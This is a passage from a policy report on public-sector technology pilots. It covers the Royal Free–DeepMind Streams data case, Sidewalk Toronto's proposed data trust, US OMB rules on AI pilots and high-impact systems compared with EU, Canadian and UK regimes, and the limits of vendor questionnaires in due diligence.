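which reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To catch a fault that affects one record in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 records, less than 2% of what the trust sent. On a live ward, staff do need the history of whoever arrives next, and nobody knows in advance who that will be. But this is a reason to connect the app to the hospital's records at launch, after patients have been told, or to send a patient's history when the laboratory receives a blood sample. The ICO was not persuaded that sharing 1.6 million records to test the app was necessary or proportionate.

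### What the Commissioner found

The ICO's press release *Royal Free* (2017) concluded that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information, and the trust had not told them enough about it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) lists the four principles of the Act that the trust had breached. They concerned fair and lawful use, excessive data, patients' rights, and the contract, which had not limited DeepMind to the minimum data and a narrow purpose.

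The trust had to do four things:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials;
- set out how it would respect its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, including steps to make the project transparent;
- commission an audit of the trial and share the results with the Commissioner.

The ICO could have fined a controller up to £500,000 but did not. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, a fine would have required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress, which would have been hard to show. The trust could also keep using the data in Streams. In 2016, Caldicott had suggested that the trust consider retrieving the records and suspend the monthly updates while nobody was using the app, which was the closest anyone in authority came to asking for the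 data back.

Responsibility for the data fell on the hospital trust. DeepMind's Suleyman and King (2017) pointed out in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that the ICO had recognized the trust as the data controller throughout, with DeepMind as its processor. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, since it stored, structured and tested the data with expertise the trust could not match. Caldicott's advisers also thought the contract read in part like an agreement between two controllers. In any free pilot where the vendor is a processor, the public body answers for decisions it may lack the technical knowledge to check. A lawsuit brought on behalf of the patients against Google and DeepMind later failed.

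Suleyman and King accepted some of the blame. They wrote that the company had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians and had overlooked the need to answer to patients and the public: "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

### Reuse, and a change of owner

The most common fear was that DeepMind would use the records to develop AI. The company always denied doing so, and an audit of the app by the law firm Linklaters supported the denial. The trust published the audit in 2018 to meet the ICO's demands. According to Royal Free London's summary, Streams used a simple decision tree and no AI, and DeepMind could use patient information only to provide the app. However, the trust had commissioned the audit, and the arrangements it examined were by then much tighter.

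The fear had some basis. According to TechCrunch, DeepMind had applied in 2015 for ethical approval to use AI on the data, though the company said it soon found that clinicians had more basic problems. A memorandum that DeepMind and the trust signed in January 2016 became public only through a freedom of information request. Powles and Hodson report that DeepMind's interests in the memorandum included data for machine learning research and a place to test products. The trust's interests included "reputational gain" from working with a partner of the highest profile, an unusually frank statement of what a public body can want from a showcase.

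The trust and DeepMind replaced the original agreement in November 2016. In a letter to Caldicott, Powis (2016), the trust's medical director, enclosed the new contracts, dated 10 November, and a privacy impact assessment for Streams dated 17 November. The assessment again came after the contract, this time by only a week, although an earlier draft may well have informed the terms.

DeepMind had promised to keep the data separate from its parent company, Google, but in November 2018 it announced that Streams and its team would move to Google. The trust replied that "nothing will change without our consent", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018), and it signed new agreements with Google's health unit in September 2019. A larger company may end up holding data that a public body gives to a small one, so the contract should require the public body's consent to any transfer.

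In the summer of 2018 the Information Commissioner was still concerned about how the audit had treated the duty of confidence, and asked for Caldicott's view in the ICO's letter *Common law duty of confidentiality* (2018). A year later the ICO told the trust that it had no outstanding concerns about the app. By then Streams had been in use for two and a half years, and nurses had said that it saved them up to two hours a day. Google later closed it down. Olsen's *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* reported that nearly every other NHS trust had stopped using it, but the Royal Free planned to keep it for the near future.

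### Sidewalk Toronto and the selection of a partner

In Toronto, the dispute over data took place before any had been collected. In 2017, Waterfront Toronto looked for a private "innovation and funding partner" to plan Quayside, a 12-acre site on the city's waterfront. Waterfront Toronto is a public corporation that the federal, provincial and city governments set up to redevelop the shore. It chose Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs, which proposed a district with sensors throughout its streets and buildings.

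Quayside would have worked as a pilot, although nobody called it one. On its website, Sidewalk discussed expanding the project to about 800 acres, and the request for proposals had called for ideas that could serve the wider eastern waterfront. In parliamentary committee evidence published by openparliament.ca, a Sidewalk representative recalled seeing an opportunity to make Toronto "the home of our marquee project".

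The Auditor General of Ontario's *Waterfront Toronto* (2018) criticized the competition that selected Sidewalk. Bidders had six weeks to answer a complex request, although Waterfront Toronto had previously allowed ten weeks for a public art project. Sidewalk had received more information than its rivals before the request came out. Waterfront Toronto's board received the first agreement on a Friday and approved it on the Monday, one day before Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and other leaders announced the project. A committee of three board members had studied the draft for a month and could not agree on whether to support it.

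Waterfront Toronto had answers to some of this. It told Ontario's Standing Committee on Public Accounts that the whole process took 159 days, since the six weeks were only the first stage and three shortlisted bidders then had 117 more days (*Waterfront Toronto*, 2021). The extra information came from early conversations with more than 50 companies, and the corporation said that much of it was public anyway. It had no real defence on the board's weekend, and conceded that it should not have moved the meeting forward to suit the politicians' announcement. The auditor also accepted that Sidewalk's proposal was by far the most comprehensive, so a longer process might have ended with the same winner.

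Sidewalk then committed US$50 million to develop the proposal that Waterfront Toronto would judge, and the legislators asked whether this was good governance. Waterfront Toronto answered that governments had pressed it to bring in private money and that it had told every bidder to expect to cover such costs. This arrangement protected taxpayers, but it also meant the vendor wrote the first draft of the rules for its own data.

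### The data trust

Sidewalk published its plan, more than 1,500 pages long, on 24 June 2019. The plan's most original part addressed who should control information gathered in public space, where people can't click "I agree" before walking past a sensor. Canadian privacy law covers personal information. Sidewalk proposed a wider category, "urban data", for data collected in physical places in the city where meaningful consent was hard to get. This would include data about people, data with the names removed, and data about things such as traffic or air quality.

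An independent body, the Urban Data Trust, would then control access to this data. A company or public agency that wanted to collect data, such as by installing pedestrian counters, would write an assessment of the project's purpose, the data it would collect, and its risks and benefits for the community. The trust would approve or reject the project. Approved applicants would sign a contract that in effect licensed them to collect the data, and the trust would make suitable data widely available so that no company could keep it to itself. The trust would start as a non-profit with a board of five and become a public agency after a legislature passed the necessary law.

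The weakest part of Sidewalk's scheme was that the trust's rules excluded "transactional data", which people supply directly by using an app, a website or a service. Members of Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, noted in *DSAP Preliminary Commentary and Questions* (2019) that the rules would cover a person's movements if a camera recorded them, but not if a phone app did. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario made the same point about a travel app in the plan, which could build a complete picture of someone's movements. A company running several such services in one neighbourhood could combine the data from each. Residents might not have another supplier for their transport or electricity, so their consent would not mean much.

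The commissioner's other main objection was to the trust's power. The elected city government would have had to ask a non-profit for permission to collect data it needed for its own services. During the first phase, no independent body would have reviewed the trust's decisions, and people affected by them would have had little recourse because they were not parties to the contracts. The trust might also approve a project that the commissioner later found unlawful. Panel members counted only one seat in five that explicitly represented the people in the data, while at least three represented organizations that collect or use it. They also questioned the word "trust", since the body would have had no legal duty to serve its beneficiaries.

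The commissioner called Sidewalk's aim of going beyond existing law "laudable" and accepted that the law was out of date. Sidewalk had identified a real gap, because a camera that counts people without recording their names may fall outside privacy law and still change how a street feels. The commissioner said the province should fill the gap with legislation, which a vendor has no standing to write.

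### The panel's criticisms and the October terms

The panel's wider complaint was that the plan was too vague to review properly. One member called it "frustratingly abstract", and others wanted diagrams of where data would flow, a single list of the proposed technologies, and commitments in case Sidewalk pulled out. They also asked for performance targets that the technology would have to meet in Quayside before Sidewalk could extend it to the next site, which would have made the district a proper pilot.

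The process also bothered panel members. Sidewalk had previewed its plan to potential supporters with few or no restrictions, while they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see one chapter in draft. They received the whole document only when the public did and had less than two months to comment. The panel noted that these were individual members' views, and many members saw merit in particular proposals.

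On the day the plan came out, Waterfront Toronto's chairman published a list of issues that Sidewalk would have to resolve before the corporation would consider the plan, including the collection, use and governance of data. On 31 October 2019, the two agreed that the project would stay within the 12 acres, that Sidewalk would drop the data trust, and that Waterfront Toronto and its governments would take charge of rules on data. The board agreed to evaluate the plan formally and to decide by 20 May 2020. The *DSAP Supplemental Report on the Sidewalk Labs Digital Innovation Appendix (DIA)* (2020), published in February by Waterfront Toronto's Digital Strategy Advisory Panel, acknowledged that much more information was now public. Sidewalk withdrew on 7 May, 13 days before the board's deadline.

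### Three accounts of the withdrawal

Sidewalk blamed the pandemic, and its chief executive, Daniel Doctoroff, wrote that economic uncertainty had made it too difficult to keep the 12-acre project financially viable without giving up core parts of the plan. The timing fits, as few developers were confident about Toronto property in May 2020. But the following month Waterfront Toronto announced that it would seek a new partner for the same land, with a focus on affordable and long-term care housing, so it evidently thought the site could still attract a developer.

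The phrase "12-acre" in that statement suggests a second explanation, that the business case had never been good at that size. The panel had raised this in 2019, when members thought that Sidewalk's new kind of fibre network would probably save money only at a much larger scale, and that the cost of its standard mounts for street sensors was hard to justify. Expansion along the waterfront might have spread these costs, but the October terms ruled that out.

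Opponents of the project credit public pressure for its failure. Residents ran a campaign called Block Sidewalk, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued. In the fullest legal study, *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*, Botero Arcila agrees that fear of surveillance drove the failure politically but argues that the cause lay in the law. Canadian privacy statutes could not handle constant data collection in public places. Waterfront Toronto, an infrastructure corporation at arm's length from elected governments, had neither the expertise nor the authority to make up for the statutes' shortcomings.

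The pressure alone did not end the project, since the board voted in October 2019 to keep evaluating it. The accounts probably describe successive steps, in which opposition and expert criticism led to the narrower terms, those terms weakened a business case that depended on growth, and the pandemic made a marginal project look hopeless. Only Sidewalk's own financial forecasts would show how much each step contributed.

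### Reviewing before or after the data moves

The two cases involved companies in the same corporate group and raised the same doubts about Google, but the reviewers had very different choices. In London, the regulators examined a transfer that had happened more than a year before. They could tell the hospital trust to do better, but they could not give patients the notice they should have had in 2015. In Toronto, the bad idea about who should govern data was still only a few chapters of a plan. No sensor had recorded a resident, and Waterfront Toronto could drop the proposed data trust by exchanging letters.

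Toronto got the order right partly by luck. Sidewalk needed land, permits and public approval before it could build, which took years, while a hospital can copy a database without anyone outside noticing. Toronto also announced its partnership at the start, which gave critics two and a half years to organize. The advisory panel couldn't block anything, but it published its comments, and Waterfront Toronto had to respond to them.

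The early review also left Toronto with no evidence on whether any of Sidewalk's technology would have worked, whereas the Royal Free ended up with an app that nurses liked. Some of the proposals might have been worth testing in a single building, using data no more sensitive than energy use. The ICO itself thought that the London trust could have met the law and still run the trial, so that case is not a reason for hospitals to avoid such projects.

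### What Toronto changed

Toronto had started to write its own rules before Sidewalk left. A 2019 city staff report said that the chief information officer was preparing a citywide policy on data privacy and governance, partly so that officials could judge Sidewalk's plan against it. That December the city consulted residents on its *Digital Infrastructure Plan* (2019). In April 2022 the city council adopted the result, the Digital Infrastructure Strategic Framework, which sets out principles that staff must consider when they choose sensors, networks and software from any vendor. The principles include privacy, security and "digital autonomy", meaning that the city should keep control over how it selects, designs and uses its technology. They apply to city staff and would not bind a private landowner with cameras. Even so, a city with such a policy can start its next negotiation from its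 own rules. Denver had no such rules for its licence plate cameras and obtained limits on data sharing only after the pilot ended.

Waterfront Toronto tightened its rules on what it tells companies before a competition, and in July 2020 it signed an agreement with the three governments on how they would make decisions together. The province moved more slowly. The Auditor General of Ontario found in 2018 that the province had no policy framework for smart cities, and in 2021 the legislators recommended creating one, backed by legislation, to cover the ownership, security and privacy of data. By November 2022 the government bodies concerned had carried out 46% of what the legislators had recommended about the waterfront, and another 30% was in progress, according to the Auditor General's *Waterfront Toronto* (2022).

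### Training on government data in 2025

The Streams contract left open whether a company may develop AI from a public body's records. US federal purchasing now has a standard rule on this, set out in M-25-22, a memorandum on buying AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, agencies must write contracts that permanently bar vendors from using the non-public data an agency enters, or the results it gets back, to train models they sell or offer to the public, unless the agency explicitly consents. The rule covers purchases that agencies opened to bids from about October 2025, and the government has since worked on a standard contract clause for AI.

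In one of the best-known showcase deals, made shortly before the rule took effect, OpenAI offered federal agencies the business version of ChatGPT in August 2025 for $1 per agency for a year. OpenAI said in its announcement that it did not train its models on what business customers typed or received, and that federal users would have the same protection. DeepMind had given similar assurances about the Royal Free's records, but OpenAI's promise was also in its standard business terms, which a customer can enforce.

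A ban on training settles only one of the six points. It leaves open how long the vendor keeps the conversations, who may read them to investigate abuse, and what the vendor deletes if the agency doesn't renew. It also doesn't cover an employee who pastes a case file into a personal account, where OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user opts out. If an agency's staff were already doing that, the one-dollar purchase may have improved privacy.

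## Safety review rules and how they treat pilots

Data terms protect the people whose records a system reads, but they don't help a person who loses a valid benefit claim because the system misjudged it. US federal agencies handle that risk under M-25-21, a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 alongside its rules on buying AI. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of agency records and interviews by the think tank Brookings, reports that the new administration left many of the older structures in place.

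M-25-21 covers AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, whatever its price, except for national security systems and pure research. Donated chatbots are therefore covered, which is an improvement on the thresholds that let agencies acquire free tools without a tender. But the way the rules apply depends heavily on whether the agency calls the project a pilot.

### Which systems count as high-impact

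The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 groups of uses are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding benefit claims. An official who thinks one of these uses doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint. The chief AI officer can reverse that conclusion at any time.

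A system can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so its classification can depend on what "principal basis" means, and OMB does not say how to measure that. Suppose a program recommends an outcome for each claim and caseworkers follow 97 of every 100 recommendations. One official could call the recommendation the principal basis because caseworkers almost never depart from it. Another could say the principal basis is the claimant's file, which the caseworker also read. OMB's account of how AI creates risk includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, but the high-impact test excludes such AI.

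Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, discussed the test in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an article from the federal technology news site FedScoop. She said it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That standard would be clearer but would also cover many trivial tools.

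Agencies can read the high-impact test narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact. But hiring and pre-employment screening are both on OMB's list.

### The seven practices and the waiver

An agency that uses high-impact AI has to follow seven minimum practices:

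1. test the system before deployment and plan for the risks;
2. complete an impact assessment before deployment and keep it up to date;
3. monitor the system for falling performance and for harm;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe when practicable;
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. let users and the public comment, and take account of what they say.

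Vendors often keep their models secret, and OMB allows for this. An agency that can't inspect a model must test it by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test cases and reviewing the results. The impact assessment has to compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, describe the data, set out the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and estimate costs and savings. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system then reviews the assessment and records any concerns before the official who accepts the risk signs it.

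Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or safely stop using the AI. An agency that can't reduce the risks properly must "cease the use of the AI", according to the memorandum's opening pages, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer may not delegate this decision, must renew the waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary.

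Agencies have set different limits on this power. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may waive any of the department's own AI rules, even its list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's reporting duties presumably still apply to the seven practices. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer could lift a prohibition with no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

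### The exemption for pilots

An agency doesn't need a waiver for a pilot. OMB exempts pilots from the seven practices on four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration;
- the chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of this;
- when possible, people who may deal with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice;
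- the agency follows the minimum practices anyway where practicable.

Of these conditions, only the certificate is a plain matter of fact. OMB does not say how many people, decisions or months count as "limited", or how many days' notice is "sufficient". Officials decide for themselves what "when possible" and "where practicable" mean. A three-week trial with 200 volunteers is limited, but an official could also call a two-year trial covering every claimant in one state limited. OMB does set numbers elsewhere in the memorandum, such as the 60 days agencies had to appoint a chief AI officer and the officer's minimum pay grade.

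Some vagueness is defensible, because the same rule has to cover a program that predicts wildfires and one that answers tax questions, and no single limit would suit both. But OMB could have required each agency to set its own limits and write them on the certificate, and it didn't. It also didn't list anything the officer must check before signing. The agency doesn't have to publish the certificate, renew it or send it to OMB, though it would have to do all three for a waiver. The officer who signs must also promote AI within the agency, and no uninvolved reviewer has to look at the pilot first.

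The exemption doesn't require a written question, a measure of success or a named person to act on the result, and only the limit on duration comes close to requiring an end date. An agency can therefore meet all four of OMB's conditions even if it can't learn anything from the pilot.

### A chatbot for benefit claims

Suppose a vendor offers a benefits agency its chatbot free for six months in two field offices. Claimants describe their circumstances to the chatbot, which asks for missing documents and then recommends that the caseworker approve or refuse the claim. OMB presumes that AI used this way is high-impact, and this example assumes that no official has persuaded the chief AI officer otherwise. The agency's duties under M-25-21 then depend on whether it treats the chatbot as a pilot or a deployment.

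| | Pilot | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | The chief AI officer certifies the pilot | An official accepts the risk and signs the impact assessment |
| Size and length | "Limited" | No limit |
| Testing before claimants use it | Where practicable | Required |
| Impact assessment with an independent reviewer | Where practicable | Required |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Where practicable | Required |
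| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Claimant's choice to take part | Opt-in and opt-out, when possible | No such duty |
| Entry in the public inventory | Yes, with a start date | Yes, with answers to nine questions about risk |
| If the agency doesn't comply | It loses the exemption | It must safely stop using the AI |

The exemption doesn't suspend other laws. The agency still has to give the chatbot a security authorization, as it does for any information system, and comply with privacy and anti-discrimination laws. A claimant the agency turned down would normally keep the right to appeal, but might not know that a chatbot had recommended the refusal.

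Claimants have more choice in the pilot than they would in the deployment, where the memorandum gives them no way to avoid the AI. OMB seems to give people a choice in exchange for weaker protection, which is fair if they can really refuse. Someone who needs this month's rent may accept the chatbot rather than risk a slower queue. The choice also depends on the agency keeping enough staff to handle claims without the chatbot. In October 2026 an Agriculture Department technology official said staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

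### Europe, Canada and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for trials, with numerical limits that M-25-21 lacks. A developer can join a regulatory sandbox, a programme for testing a system under a regulator's supervision and to an agreed plan. Outside a sandbox, a developer that wants to try a high-risk system on real people must send a test plan to the national authority that polices products on the market. Under the 2024 text, if the authority does not respond within 30 days, the test in most cases counts as approved. The test may run for six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The people running the test must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The benefits chatbot would come under these rules, because the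 Act classes AI that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk.

These rules are for systems that are not yet on the market. If a vendor brings a product it already sells for this purpose, the trial is ordinary use, and the public body has the same duties as any other user. Before first use, it must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes who will be affected, how long and how often the body will use the system, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and how people can complain. It then notifies the regulator of the results. A six-month trial in two offices would need the same assessment as a national launch.

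This duty is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the chatbot, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to another law firm, VdA. The fundamental rights assessment moves to December 2027 along with users' other duties, as the compliance website Agent Liability EU had expected before the amendment passed. The amendment also strengthened the sandboxes and real-world testing, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But until December 2027 a public body has little reason to choose supervised testing, since it can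 put a finished product into use without the assessment. European data protection law still applies, and it requires its own assessment where the risk to people is high.

Canada's federal government has used an Algorithmic Impact Assessment since 2019. Officials answer roughly a hundred questions on a system that makes or supports decisions about the public, such as how long its effects would last and whether people could reverse them. The answers produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum, that places the system in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Good safeguards can lower the score by a fixed amount. The level determines how much outside review, explanation and human involvement the system needs. The department must publish the result before the system goes into production.

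The Canadian directive doesn't cover systems in test environments. Officials could try to use that exclusion for a pilot, but a chatbot that influences real claims is hard to describe as being in a test environment. The Canadian rule has a clear advantage over the American one because it depends on whether the system affects actual clients, not on whether its sponsors call it a pilot. Its weakness is that officials score their own projects.

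Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has departments publish a record of what a tool does, why they use it, what data it draws on and how people oversee it. In 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments, for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with people directly. The record includes the tool's phase, and one option is a pilot, so a department can publish a record while a trial is running. But the department doesn't have to pass a test or get approval, and it may have started the trial before it writes the record.

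| Regime | Does it apply to a pilot? | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | The seven practices apply "where practicable" if the pilot meets four conditions | The chief AI officer certifies the pilot |
| EU, sandbox | Yes, for developers that join one | The national authority and the developer agree the plan |
| EU, real-world testing | Yes, for high-risk systems not yet on the market | The market authority approves the plan, usually by silence if it doesn't answer |
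| EU, fundamental rights assessment | From December 2027, if the pilot puts a finished high-risk product into use | The public body is responsible and notifies the market authority |
| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Yes, once the system is in production; not in a test environment | A senior official in charge of the programme completes it; the department's head approves level III systems and the Treasury Board level IV |
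| UK, transparency standard | A department can publish a record for a pilot | Nobody approves it; the record names a senior responsible owner |

### What the federal inventories show

US agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, built from OMB's combined file for 2025, counts 3,611 uses in 41 agencies. About one in eight (440) were pilots. Another 1,479 were in development or on order, 1,040 were deployed, and 314 were retired. The remaining 338 fall into none of these stages.

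It is hard to learn much about the 440 pilots. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a pilot as a use that an agency has deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity", which does little to define the word. For further context, OMB refers officials to the paragraph on waivers, but the pilot exemption is in the paragraph before it. The form has a field for a pilot's start date but none for its end date, the number of people it affects, or whether the chief AI officer certified it. Agencies have to answer the nine questions about risk only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so they can report a high-impact pilot without mentioning any safeguards.

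The most alarming statistics cover pilots and unfinished systems, whose owners didn't have to answer, as well as deployed ones. Among all 445 high-impact systems, AI Analytics reports that only 16 had an established appeal process and that agencies gave no answer on any given safeguard for about 71%. Brookings looked only at deployed high-impact uses, a fairer group, and still found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information. Both counts use the 2025 inventories, and agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

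For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline. The rules made some agencies act. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine answers for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. Others, including the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update, although Homeland Security was working through a partial government shutdown.

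Agencies could also avoid the practices by relabeling a system. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" to "pre-deployment" or "retired", which exempted them. If staff stopped using those systems, the department did what OMB asked, but outsiders cannot tell from the inventory whether they stopped. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft assistants at one of its laboratories as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These changes may well be correct, since office assistants are seldom used to decide anyone's rights.

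FedScoop described only one waiver in use. It excused a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool, which searches documents for lessons from past work, from independent review, though the laboratory's parent department had already classed the tool as not high-impact. Agencies publish waivers on their own websites, so there may be others. Given how many answers are missing, waivers are probably scarce less because agencies comply fully than because they have easier ways to avoid the requirements. An agency must publicly justify a waiver every year, while a pilot needs one certificate and a use ruled out of the high-impact category needs one written explanation.

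The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that OMB's list presumes are high-impact but that agencies ruled were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that the Biden-era rules had flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and only 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Some of the 32 are the kind of system the rules are meant to cover.

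### New York City's voluntary reviews

Federal pilots are exempt from compulsory rules, but auditors in New York City found that many of the rules there were not compulsory at all. In 2023 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how city agencies governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The sample included the police, the schools, the buildings department and the children's services agency. The auditors found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" and recommended that the city adopt a single framework for AI, identify the gaps in existing policy, and adopt policies to close them.

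DiNapoli's office published a follow-up report on 27 August 2026. The city had "partially implemented" all three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of individual tools. But the assessments were voluntary or advisory, and the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*. The technology office had still not written requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

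A city that doesn't require agencies to assess AI tools has no need to exempt pilots. The city still had no such requirement when it launched a public chatbot, MyCity, in October 2023, eight months after the first audit came out. The auditors also found no formal process for the public to raise concerns about AI systems. City laws passed in 2025 require a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to evaluate the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. When the follow-up report appeared, the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced little else about the office's work.

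The city documented a record number of algorithmic tools in its March 2026 annual report. Agencies may be using more tools or getting better at disclosing them, and because they report their own use, it is hard to tell which.

### Do pilots deserve lighter rules?

A full impact assessment requires information that nobody has before a trial. Under M-25-21, an agency has to state the expected benefit with specific metrics or analysis, compare it with the existing process, and estimate the savings. An agency that has never used the chatbot would have to copy the vendor's figures or guess, and the official who accepts the risk would be approving unverified estimates. An assessment could also take longer than the trial. Officials who faced six months of paperwork for a three-month pilot might give up the idea, or skip the pilot and buy the system based on the vendor's claims, which would be worse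 for claimants.

Government technologists who had taken pilots to full scale told Brookings that they needed a supervisor who explicitly gave them room to experiment. The study describes a risk-averse culture in which even talented staff fall back on conventional methods. It also warns that AI is changing so fast that a system may be obsolete before its pilot reaches scale.

But the argument justifies much less than the exemption allows. The agency can test the chatbot beforehand on old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. It doesn't need trial results to train caseworkers, decide who oversees them, set up a complaints process, or tell claimants how to appeal. Most of the impact assessment can also be done before the trial, including the sections on data and possible harm and the independent review. Only the figures for benefits and savings have to wait for the trial, and the agency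 could mark them as provisional.

What remains is the cost in staff time, and for a small trial it seems reasonable to do less. The difficulty is that a small trial is not necessarily a safe one. If a system handles *n* claims, wrongly recommends refusal in a fraction *e* of them, and checks and appeals correct a fraction *r* of these mistakes, the number of people who wrongly lose their benefit is

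*n* × *e* × (1 − *r*).

A national deployment with a million claims, a 1% error rate and checks that catch 90% of mistakes would harm 1,000 people. A pilot with 20,000 claims, a 5% error rate and no working checks would also harm 1,000, but each claimant would be 50 times as likely to be harmed. OMB's exemption limits scale, which reduces the number of claims (*n*), but it also makes testing and appeals optional in practice, which allows the error rate (*e*) to rise and the share of errors caught (*r*) to fall. The people in a pilot are real claimants from the first day, and what the agency learns mostly benefits others.

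An agency can avoid much of this conflict by starting with a shadow trial, in which the chatbot makes recommendations on live claims but caseworkers decide without seeing them. Nobody loses a benefit because of a wrong recommendation, and the agency can compare the chatbot's choices with those of its staff, which gives it its own error rate to put in the impact assessment before a live trial. The agency still needs a legal basis for letting the chatbot read the claims, as the Royal Free learned when it tested Streams on patients' records. A shadow trial also can't reveal whether tired caseworkers would start to approve whatever the chatbot recommends, so the agency eventually has to run a live trial.

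## What checks on a vendor find and miss

An agency decides to work with a vendor before it runs even a shadow trial. That decision rests on due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a vendor and its product before committing. A thorough buyer sends the vendor a questionnaire, watches a demonstration, asks for a security certificate, calls earlier customers, looks at the company's finances and has a lawyer read the contract. Officials who accept a free pilot often skip most of these checks, because many public bodies carry them out as part of the tender.

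Six checks give six separate chances to catch a bad product only if their evidence comes from different places. Suppose each of three checks misses a certain fault 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same vendor statement, and miss the fault only when the vendor left it out, the extra checks add nothing and the figure stays at 30%. It therefore matters who produced and paid for the evidence behind each check.

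### A form with 23 questions

All the evidence in a questionnaire comes from the vendor. The best-studied example in government is the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. Its 23 open-ended questions cover the system's purpose, training data and performance, and how the vendor manages risks. More than 300 public bodies use the form, and the coalition publishes completed ones in a searchable registry. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each government to judge their quality.

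Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms. Two researchers separately scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. For training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Some of the others gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so a city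 could not compare two products on the same test.

These scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not how good its product is. A careful company could get a 1 because its lawyers were cautious about disclosure, and a buyer reading that form could not tell it apart from a careless company.

### Why vendors disclose so little

Some of the vendors' reasons for withholding information are reasonable. A company's written answers to a public body may become public under freedom of information laws, and one vendor worried that they could go "right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build on a model from a larger company, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and can't see what data went into it.

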